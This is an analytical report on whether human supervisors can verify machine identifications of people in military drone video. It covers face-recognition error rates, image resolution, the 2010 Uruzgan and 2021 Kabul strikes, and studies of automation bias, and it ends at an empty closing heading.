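Scores like these are not probabilities, which can't exceed 1. FarSight accepts a one-to-one match at 0.79 and a match from a search at 1.16. Testers give a score meaning by measuring how often pairs of different people exceed it. Where to set the threshold then depends on the use. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists tolerance of false positives and whether a human examiner will review the output among the ways uses differ. An army that relies on a supervisor to reject false matches has a reason to set the threshold lower, but a lower threshold also sends the supervisor more of them.

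A system cannot identify a person by face if the person looks away or the camera is too far off. Body shape changes with clothing and pose, and gait with clothing and walking speed. FarSight combines all three and gives less weight to whichever is of poor quality in the clip. It also runs blurred faces through a program that corrects for turbulence in the air. Such programs can add false details that alter a person's apparent identity, so the team trained theirs to preserve the features that matter for recognition. In a test on faces the team filmed from far away or above, the correction raised the share of true matches that FarSight accepted only slightly, from 62.9 to 64.1 per cent, at a setting that also accepted one in a thousand non-matching pairs.

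### How a longer list produces more false matches

Let *f* be the false-match rate per comparison, the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*. If the drone films a man who is not on the list, and the software compares him with *N* stored people, the chance that it avoids a false match every time is (1 − *f*)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

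1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

A program that errs once in 10,000 comparisons (*f* = 0.0001) would wrongly name somebody in about 63 per cent of searches where *N* = 10,000.

| People on the list | Chance of a false match if *f* is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if *f* is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

The two columns cover the range that *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) describes as common in face-recognition tests. The paper argues that a result means little unless the testers also state the threshold and the number of people and comparisons.

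The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but in practice they are not. A blurred face may resemble many stored faces at once. The average number of false matches per search would still be *N* × *f*, or one in the example, but some searches would return several and more would return none than if the comparisons were independent. The true chance of at least one false match would therefore be below 63 per cent. The choice of people on the list can instead raise the risk, because testers measure *f* as an average over the pairs they compare. If everyone on an army's list is a man of fighting age from the same few valleys, and some of them are brothers, an innocent man from one of those valleys will probably match somebody on the list more often than *f* would imply.

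In FarSight's own tests, when a face was visible, the system accepted 83.1 per cent of true matches at a false-match rate of one in a thousand. With about 880 people on the test list, that rate works out to a false match in about 59 per cent of searches for people who were not on the list. The team had to raise the threshold to reduce false matches to 1 per cent of these searches, and the system then missed 44.9 per cent of the people who were on the list, compared with 16.9 per cent before.

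Some lists are much longer. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). How Ukraine uses them is not public. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a search through 2 billion images would return about 2,000 false matches on average. A user could look only at the few closest matches, but the right person might not be among them, or in the collection at all.

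### The best results from long range and from drones

BRIAR has produced the largest public body of results on this problem. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme's testing team made much of the footage. Volunteers stood or walked about in a marked ten-metre square while surveillance cameras, specialised long-range cameras and drones filmed them. Some pretended to take a phone call, stacked boxes or passed a weighted backpack around. The cameras were up to 1,000 metres away and pointed down at angles of up to 50 degrees. According to the paper, recognition technology "still suffers greatly" in such settings.

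*VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate challenge that tested drones more directly. Ten teams tried to match people between drone video and video from the ground. The drones filmed from heights of 5.8 to 120 metres. The footage showed 371 volunteers on university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India, and they changed clothes between sessions.

| Test | Task and conditions | Best result |
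|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, face visible | Find a person on a list of about 880; long range or steep angle, including drones; false alarms in 1% of searches | Missed 44.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, face hidden or unusable | As above | Missed 69.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, figures from NIST | Find a person on a list of about 560; BRIAR footage; false alarms in 1% of searches | Missed 32% |
| Tu and colleagues, faces | Decide whether two sets of BRIAR images show one person; one false match per million | Accepted 88.9% of true pairs |
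| Tu and colleagues, bodies only | As above | Accepted 10.8% of true pairs |
| Hambarde and colleagues | Pick the ground video that shows the person in a drone video | First choice correct for 37.8% |

These results are much better than earlier ones. The previous version of FarSight missed 79.2 per cent on the task in the first row. In the NIST test, FarSight missed 32 per cent, while two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent of the same people. Even at the best of these rates, a supervisor would have many errors to catch. Suppose 1,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the list. At FarSight's rates in the NIST test, the software would find about seven of the ten and raise about ten false alarms among the other 990, so more than half of the names that reached the supervisor would be wrong.

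Height made the largest difference in the drone challenge. The organisers scored each team, out of 100 per cent, on how near the top of its results it placed the correct videos. When teams matched drone video to ground video, the average score fell from 33.2 per cent at low altitude to 17.7 per cent at the greatest heights. Scores were about three points lower when the camera pointed straight down than when it filmed at an angle. The teams' first choices were right more often when they started with a ground video and searched the drone footage, as an army with a file on its target might do. The best team's first choice was then correct for 69.7 per cent of people, probably because each person appeared in many drone videos and any one of them counted. But its score for placing all the correct videos near the top was lower, at 35.4 per cent compared with 43.9 per cent when it started with drone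 video.

A large military drone flies far higher than 120 metres but carries a much longer lens, so these heights do not apply directly to it. Lenses may also explain why tests disagree about distance. *GaitFace* (2026) found four standard face-recognition models "practically ineffective" at 100 metres, where the faces in its footage were small. NIST found recognition possible at 300 metres even through strong turbulence, and significantly worse from 650 metres, but its subjects cooperated and its cameras had long lenses.

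A model's training data matters about as much as the camera's optics. Tu and colleagues compared a face model trained on BRIAR footage with one trained on pictures from the web. When each model averaged all the frames of a person, at one false match per million, the BRIAR model accepted 75 per cent of true pairs and the web model 8.5 per cent. Discarding frames that the model was likely to misread, and giving more weight to the most recognisable of the rest, raised these figures to 88.9 and 59.8 per cent. An army that starts fighting in a country whose people, clothes and landscape are missing from its training footage may at first get results nearer the lower figures. BRIAR footage would be of limited help in many places, since the volunteers in its third and fourth collections overwhelmingly described themselves as white. They also had no reason to cover their faces or hide from the drones.

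### What appears on the screen

The supervisor sees very little of this. A typical display shows the video with a box around the figure, a label, perhaps a score, and a short clip to replay. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that when the Pentagon first sent its Project Maven software to the Middle East in 2017, the program labelled people, vehicles and types of building in drone video, and a linked tool put each object on a map. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now runs much of Maven. The agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that other military platforms receive Maven's detections, that the agency wants its software to improve "positive ID", and that it plans to supply models for autonomous systems. A supervisor may therefore see a box that came from a different system, on a display that doesn't show the uncertainty its developers knew about.

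The supervisor's screen can easily leave out facts that would help in judging a match. In NIST's illustration, the search that wrongly put Mary first gave her a score of 2.901 and gave Marcia, the right answer, 2.798. If the screen shows only the top name, the supervisor can't see how close the second one was. The screen may also omit the threshold, the length of the list, the age of the stored photograph and whether the track broke on the way. When a score combines face and body, the supervisor may not be able to tell which evidence produced it. In the method Tu and colleagues used, a missing face adds nothing to the total, so a score may rest on the body alone, which is by far weaker evidence than the face.

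The supervisor can't tell from the sharpness of a picture whether the software can recognise the face. Tu and colleagues found that the software may recognise blurred faces and fail on clear ones. Existing programs for rating face images may be little better than a glance. On BRIAR footage, the best program's ranking had a correlation of 0.50 with how well the face model could recognise each image, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the display shows a face after correction for turbulence, the correction program may have added some of the detail that makes it look convincing.

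The video omits the most when the machine identified the person from other data. Israel's Lavender system reportedly ranked people by a risk score based on patterns of phone calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, though Wood and colleagues note that this account comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Drone video can confirm that a man has left a particular house, but not whether he made the calls, borrowed the phone, or kept moving because of the bombing. A supervisor who has only the video can check that the weapon is aimed at the man the software selected, but can't check why it selected him.

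For a face match, the supervisor can at least compare the stored photograph with the clip if the display shows them side by side, but the comparison is difficult. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, describes identifying people from aerial footage as "very challenging, even for humans".

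## What a person can tell from drone footage

A supervisor can check a machine's identification on video only if the picture holds enough detail for the judgement. In 1957 and 1958 John Johnson, a scientist at a US Army night-vision laboratory, worked out how much detail observers need to make out military targets. His thresholds, now known as the Johnson criteria, are given as the number of line pairs (a dark stripe beside a light one) that a viewer could distinguish across the narrower side of the target. To succeed half the time, a viewer needs about one line pair to detect that something is there, four to recognise what sort of thing it is and 6.4 to identify it more closely. Doubling the detail raises the success rate to about 95 per cent. The army has since adopted a measure that also accounts for contrast, but Johnson's figures remain a useful rule of thumb.

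Each line pair takes at least two pixels, so the thresholds come to about 2, 8 and 13 pixels. "Identify" here means telling a man from a woman, or one model of tank from another. Recognising a particular stranger usually requires the face. Researchers measure the detail in a face by the number of pixels between the pupils, which in adults are about 6.3 centimetres apart. In *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025), untrained viewers compared faces. They were right about half the time with ten pixels between the pupils, no better than guessing, and about two times in three with 30 pixels.

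The table converts these figures for a person half a metre across and a video picture 1,280 pixels wide.

| Judgement | Detail in the picture | Size of one pixel at the target | Width of the whole view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is there (right half the time) | 2 pixels across the body | 25 cm | 320 m |
| It is a person (right half the time) | 8 pixels across the body | 6 cm | 80 m |
| It is a man, not a woman (right half the time) | 13 pixels across the body | 4 cm | 50 m |
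| Two faces belong to one person (guesswork) | 10 pixels between the pupils | 6 mm | 8 m |
| Two faces belong to one person (two thirds right) | 30 pixels between the pupils | 2 mm | 2.7 m |

At five centimetres per pixel, a viewer could tell more often than not that the figure beside the convoy's road is a person, but the person's pupils would be about one pixel apart. To see the face, the crew would have to zoom in until the picture was a few metres wide, and would then lose sight of everyone else nearby.

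Real footage often shows less than its pixel count would allow. With the same lens, doubling the distance halves the number of pixels across a figure, and a steep angle hides the face. At night crews rely on heat cameras, which show differences in temperature but not the colours of clothing. Heat radiation also has a longer wavelength than visible light, so a lens of the same size resolves less detail. Software then compresses the video for transmission, which discards some of the remaining fine detail. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test in which 80 people compared photographs with stills from security cameras, compressed to between 92 and 32 kilobits per second. Accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 18 per cent as the quality dropped.

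### Matching strangers' faces

People make mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, even in good photographs. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained viewers judged whether two sharp, well-lit photographs showed the same person, and they were right 89.9 per cent of the time. The matching photographs were taken in a single session, so the person's appearance had not changed. In a University of Kent test, 60 untrained viewers compared a passport-style photograph with a student-card picture taken, on average, almost nine months apart, and they got only 66 per cent right.

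Merino and colleagues took pairs of police mugshots and shrank one picture in each. Their 100 participants, all students or employees at a university, had 15 seconds for each of 320 pairs.

| Pixels between the pupils | Correct answers | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% |

The viewers' certainty hardly fell as their answers became worthless. The score of 35.9 per cent is below chance partly because the team seems to have counted "unsure" as incorrect. But the certainty figure implies that at most 29 per cent of answers were "unsure", so at least a third of the answers at five pixels were wrong rather than unsure. The team also deliberately chose hard pairs, using a face-recognition program to find different men who looked alike and pictures of the same man that did not. This makes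 the test more relevant to a supervisor's task, because the false matches a supervisor sees would mostly be between people who look alike. In other ways the test was easier than drone video, since every face looked straight at the camera in even light.

The same program also judged the shrunken pairs. It got 95.3 per cent right at ten pixels, where the people were guessing, and failed only at five pixels. So there seems to be a range of image sizes at which software can still match a face but an untrained supervisor looking at the same picture cannot tell whether the match is correct.

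Training helps when the picture is good. In a study that Merino and colleagues summarise, 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with stills from surveillance footage. They were right 94 to 99 per cent of the time on the best stills and 45 to 54 per cent on the worst. Experts seem to make better use of the detail in a picture, but they can't recover detail the camera didn't record. In a 2018 test on 20 hard pairs of photographs, untrained students reached a median of 68 per cent. Forensic examiners did better as a group, and so did super-recognisers, who have no training but an unusual natural ability with faces. The test used ordinary indoor and outdoor photographs, so it doesn't show that either group would keep its advantage with a face ten pixels wide.

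### Recognising people filmed by a drone

The most direct evidence comes from a football match at a British university. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues filmed 14 players from the side of the pitch with a small drone that flew no higher than 15 metres (*Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone*, 2017).

In the first experiment, 40 students compared a sharp photograph of a face with three drone stills and decided whether they showed the same man. With the better of two cameras, the students recognised 48 per cent of true matches and rejected 73 per cent of false ones. If half the pairs a supervisor saw were true matches, a supervisor who performed at these rates would be right about 64 per cent of the time when answering "same man" and about 59 per cent of the time when answering "different man".

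Familiarity helped much less with the drone footage than it usually does with poor security footage, in which people can often recognise someone they know. Ten members of the players' football group who had missed the match named 36 per cent of the players they knew and gave the wrong name for 27 per cent. Seventeen university colleagues of the players named 8 per cent correctly and 16 per cent wrongly. The researchers then showed 16 members of the group ten-second clips, which showed how the players moved as well as the shape of their bodies. These viewers still named only about a third of the men they knew, although they gave those men fewer wrong names, perhaps because the moving picture made them more cautious. Seven of the viewers appeared in the clips, and only three of them recognised themselves.

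The last experiment used a simpler task. Thirty people who didn't know the players judged the sex, race and age of each one from a drone still, and another thirty did the same from the sharp photographs. All the players were men. Viewers answered "male" 63 per cent of the time for the drone stills and 99 per cent for the photographs. From the drone stills, they chose the right ten-year age band 27 per cent of the time. They could answer "cannot tell", so some of the shortfall comes from viewers who were unsure rather than wrong.

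The samples were small, and Bindemann and colleagues call their drone a limited proxy for military ones. Other conditions made the task easier: daylight, a plain green background, a short list of possible men and nobody trying to hide. A military drone has a longer lens but flies higher. If its image of a person contains no more pixels than this camera's did, there is little reason to expect a supervisor to identify people better than these viewers did.

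### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone followed two SUVs and a pickup truck along dirt roads in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The drone was nearly three miles up, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. Its crew sat in Nevada, while analysts called screeners watched the same video in Florida and sent comments by text chat. American special operations soldiers and Afghan troops were in a village some miles ahead of the vehicles. The ground commander could not see the vehicles and relied on the drone's crew to say whether Taliban reinforcements were in them.

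*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a post by the geographer Derek Gregory on the blog Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the crew's conversation from the investigation file. The heat camera showed cold spots on the passengers' chests. The pilot suggested that they were wrapping things in their clothes to prevent positive identification, which made the failure to see weapons a reason for suspicion. The camera operator said of a spot in the back of the truck, "It's all their guns." When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, he took that as something the Taliban do.

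The screeners reported one child at 5:36 a.m. and two children soon after. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot reported two "possible" children to the soldiers on the ground. The screeners then described a man helping a child into a vehicle. Around the same time, the crew thought they saw a scuffle, and the pilot reported a potential use of human shields. Two hours later, in an exchange quoted in Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011), the pilot passed on a count of 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The soldiers asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, and the pilot answered "early teens".

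The vehicles were in fact carrying 30 civilians, according to the military investigation described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Some were women, and one later recalled that both men and women had got out to pray. Helicopters attacked with missiles and rockets, and stopped when a crew noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The attack killed up to 23 people and wounded 12. Even then, some people watching the video live at first thought the vehicles had hit a roadside bomb, according to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on Geographical Imaginations.

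Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, wrote that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed two command posts for failing to analyse the crew's reports. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* adds that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

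Poor pictures probably explain why nobody counted the women, but the screeners saw the children and said so, and their warning became weaker each time someone passed it on. The screeners' commander had doubled the number of people watching, but they all had the same narrow view, and the crew, which spoke to the soldiers by radio, could still soften what the screeners reported.

### Kabul, August 2021

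On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that intelligence had linked to a further attack. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. When a white one stopped at a compound that analysts associated with the armed group ISIS-K, drones followed it for eight hours.

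At a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published, General Kenneth McKenzie described what the drones filmed. Men got out of the car at the compound and collected a bag. The car picked up a passenger with another bag and stopped at an office, where men unloaded bags and jugs. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot with items that the strike team judged to be explosives. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man walked up to it. The team took him for an accomplice, reported two adult men and no one else, and fired a missile two minutes later.

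The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the office belonged to his employer. The containers held water, which he was taking home because the supply there was unreliable. The strike killed three men and seven children. Officials later cited a large second explosion as evidence of a bomb, but a propane tank behind the car most likely caused it.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's summary of his findings, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It found no violation of law. The team's reaction to a computer bag illustrates the bias. The airport bomber had used one, so when the team saw someone hand over a computer bag, "it wasn't lost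 on people", Said said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. He thought the intelligence itself was probably sound and the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car.

The team correctly described much of what it saw, such as men exchanging a bag and loading heavy containers into a car. But it misinterpreted these acts, and eight hours of watching strengthened the mistake because each ordinary errand seemed to fit what the team already believed. A machine's label could give a reviewer a first belief in the same way. Said recommended a "red team", people whose job during an operation is to argue against the prevailing interpretation.

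### Live video and recordings

Replaying the footage of the Kabul strike revealed people the team had missed while watching live. During the strike the team saw two men. When reports of civilian deaths arrived, it replayed the footage and found partly hidden figures moving in the compound. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, Said's investigators looked at the video from two minutes before the launch and found a child whom nobody had noticed at the time. Nine seconds before the launch, four adults and two children were visible.

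Said thought the child was easy to miss, and that a viewer would have to be "no kidding looking for it". *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, by a former US official in Just Security, calls this remarkably generous and asks why nobody present had been trained to look for children. The two views are compatible. People following a car and preparing a missile can easily overlook a small figure that somebody with no other task would find. But the reviewers also already knew that children had died there, while a supervisor who replays a clip before a strike doesn't know what it may contain.

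Pausing and replaying footage helps most with things that viewers overlooked, and much less with a face that is too small to recognise. In studies cited by Merino and colleagues, people compared faces about as accurately after two seconds as with unlimited time. Enlarging a paused frame adds no detail. A second viewer is more useful, provided they don't just agree after hearing the first viewer's answer, because several people's combined judgements about faces are significantly more accurate than one person's.

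Someone reviewing a recording can't direct the camera. A crew watching live, or nearly live because of the transmission delay, can zoom in, circle round to see a face from the front, or wait to see where someone goes. A reviewer sees only what the camera filmed, between start and end points chosen by a person or a program. If the clip starts when the software first labels an object a rifle, it could leave out the previous ten minutes, when the man holding the object was digging with it. Many live viewers can't direct the camera either. In Kabul, the support teams could add context for the strike team only through a secure chat.

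### Which claims the picture can support

Drone footage is good evidence that a person is present, roughly where they are and which way they are moving. It can often show that someone is carrying something. Whether a viewer can tell that the object is a rifle depends on the image's resolution and on how the person handles it. A close, sharp view of someone firing it would be enough.

Drone footage is much weaker evidence that somebody is absent than that somebody is present. "No females" in Uruzgan and "two adult males" in Kabul were partly claims about who was not there, and both were false. A viewer who sees no children may be looking at a wall with children behind it. Video is therefore more useful to a supervisor for stopping an attack than for approving one. A glimpse of bright clothing made the helicopter crew in Uruzgan cease fire, but hours of footage without such a glimpse had not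 shown that the convoy was military.

Reviewers can rarely tell from drone footage who a stranger is. If a source on the ground has identified a man leaving a house, they can follow him as long as the camera never loses him, but the identification is only as reliable as the source. Allegiance is even harder to establish unless the person wears a recognisable uniform or takes part in an attack on camera.

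People infer intent from what they already know, because a picture does not show it. Ramos (2026) explains this from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. He was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when he authorised an attack after radio intercepts, snipers with powerful scopes and a machine-gun team had all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still argues that people should make the decision to attack in ground combat, because a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and only human judgement can weigh the context. That argument is strongest for a soldier who knows the road and has watched the village for weeks. A supervisor with a short clip and a label has little of that context, and would need someone to supply it before the check could cover what the child was doing.

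## How people judge when a machine has already given its answer

The students who compared faces with stills from a drone judged from the pictures alone. A supervisor checking a machine's identification starts with the machine's answer, shown on the screen as a box and a label.

People can trust a machine's answer too much or too little. Automation bias can lead a supervisor to accept a wrong identification, or to overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. Either may get a farmer killed, if an officer accepts software's wrong label of him as a fighter or overrules its correct label of him as a civilian.

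### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave people a simulated drone mission and a robot partner whose advice was random. In the first experiment, 135 students made twelve decisions each. For each decision, a student saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph carried a symbol, either a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. The robot agreed in half the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of the right answer. The student then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

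When the robot agreed with them, students kept their identification 98.8 per cent of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications and 61.9 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but in the trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The drop in accuracy across all twelve trials was about half as large, because students almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed with it.

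In the second experiment, 423 American adults worked online with one of three animated robots and deferred even more. They reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Random advice could push accuracy below chance in these trials because most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. The robot's manner made little difference. People changed their minds in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and in 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, which is much closer to what a supervisor would see.

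The confidence ratings are at least as worrying as the reversals. Students who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it (about 48 out of 100) than they had been in their own (about 49). Students whose answer the robot agreed with became 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. A supervisor who reports being surer after seeing the machine's label may likewise have learned nothing about the target.

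Participants were more resistant to changing their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. But a supervisor who sees the machine's nomination first has not yet judged anyone to be a civilian, so they may have no such answer to defend.

The participants were less foolish than these results may suggest. They were unsure of their own memories, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. The robot said that it could make mistakes but presented itself as programmed for this kind of imagery. A robot that was right nine times in ten would still have disagreed with them in about four of the twelve trials. The random robot disagreed in six, so the number of disagreements was little evidence that its answers were random.

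Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to model how armed forces identify targets, and they call for tests on people with military or police experience. Another limit is that the task tested memory for symbols. When the photograph reappeared, nothing in it distinguished enemies from civilians, so participants could not settle a disagreement by looking more closely. A supervisor can replay the clip. The experiments are therefore most relevant where the picture is too poor for a viewer to check the label, such as when a face is only ten pixels wide.

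### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment that let participants check advice against a picture. Horowitz and Kahn cite fatal accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003 among their reasons for studying the subject. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants played ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their own. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing.

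Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after getting advice. How often they switched on an AI's advice depended somewhat on their knowledge of AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology and that more knowledge corrects this. These differences are fairly small, though, and switching does not necessarily show bias, because people also switch when good advice corrects a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had reason to want help.

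In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper gives two sets of switching rates, one in its summary of all the rounds with advice and a lower one in its comparison of advisers. It also reports how often people followed the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could check the aircraft against a guide.

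| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, summary of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switched, comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

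Cadets followed advice less often than civilians on every measure, and they paid more attention to how well the adviser had reportedly been tested. In the comparison of advisers, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians' rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent, so the description made almost no difference to them. It hardly mattered to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

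The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the advice was right in only about half the rounds. If people rejected correct advice in 45 per cent of all rounds, they rejected about nine in ten of the AI's correct answers, which seems implausible. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how common algorithm aversion is, though it can be lethal. They cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected their combat system's correct identification of an airliner in 1988.

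Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent, and people who can do a task need less advice. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. However, the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. A student filling in a twelve-minute survey is also in a different position from an operator near the end of a shift.

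Cadets followed wrong advice 8 per cent of the time, whereas Holbrook's participants gave way in most disagreements. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the aircraft study seems to count every round with wrong advice, including rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake. If the civilians' first answers were right about half the time, as in practice, they gave way in roughly a third of disagreements. That is still far below Holbrook's figures, most likely because participants could check the advice against the aircraft and the guide.

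### Checking a face-recognition match

The civilian job most like a supervisor's is reviewing the output of face-recognition software. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) reports a test of passport officers, who look through a list of the candidates the software ranks as most similar to an applicant and decide whether any is the same person. Untrained students made mistakes on more than half the lists, even though the pictures were passport photographs that had passed quality checks. Officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better.

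That test measured how well people check, but it did not isolate the influence of the machine's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) isolated it in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* by asking 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person. The label shifted their ratings equally whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. This suggests that part of what people call automation bias is a more general tendency to follow any existing answer. Telling people to disregard the answer may not help much. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), wrong labels lowered people's accuracy even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

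A label may also affect what people think they see. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a criminal suspect and three candidates whom face-recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers assigned the candidates' confidence scores at random, and participants thought the candidate with the high score looked most like the suspect. In a separate task, randomly assigned biographical details that hinted at guilt had the same effect. A supervisor might therefore sincerely report a resemblance that came from the confidence score or the intelligence file.

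Warning people that the software is unreliable has done little to improve their judgement. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people compared faces with help from a real program that was about 93 per cent accurate. They were told that its accuracy was 95 per cent in one block of trials, 70 per cent in another and unknown in a third. The stated accuracy made no significant difference to how well they handled the program's mistakes. When it was wrong, they did worse than they had with no advice. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) reported a similar result for masked faces. Reviewers were right 67 to 70 per cent of the time whether the stated accuracy was 65 or 95 per cent. The cadets did respond to a description of how well tested their adviser was, but their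 visual task was easier and they had been given much more training, so it is unclear whether they would do so when comparing blurred faces.

People also overrule software that is right. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants the answers of a program that got all 160 pairs of faces right, and told them it had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar pairs. Anyone who copied its answers would have had a perfect score. Participants were more accurate with the program's help than without it, but none reached 100 per cent.

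*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports both kinds of mistake in a single experiment. The 129 participants had help from a simulated program that was right 92.3 per cent of the time. On average they scored lower than the program would have alone, and their accuracy fell when it gave a wrong answer. People in this position need to distinguish the machine's correct answers from its wrong ones, and telling them to trust it more or less would not by itself help them do that.

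Performance varies widely between individuals. In Kokje's first experiment, between 30 and 40 of the 94 participants outscored the program, depending on the condition. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports that people who did well with a machine's help tended to be good at comparing faces without it. It also found that people trusted automation more after using the program, so working supervisors may defer more than newcomers do.

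A supervisor who saw a similarity score instead of only the word "match" could in principle be more sceptical of borderline matches. In Mueller's experiments, people who saw scores were less inclined to say "match" than people who saw only the program's verdict, and they adjusted their confidence when a score was near the threshold. But they were no better overall at telling matches from mismatches. Kokje and colleagues found that adding a score to the verdict improved accuracy slightly when the program was right but did not help when it was wrong, which is when a supervisor would most need help.

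### Mistakes that seldom occur

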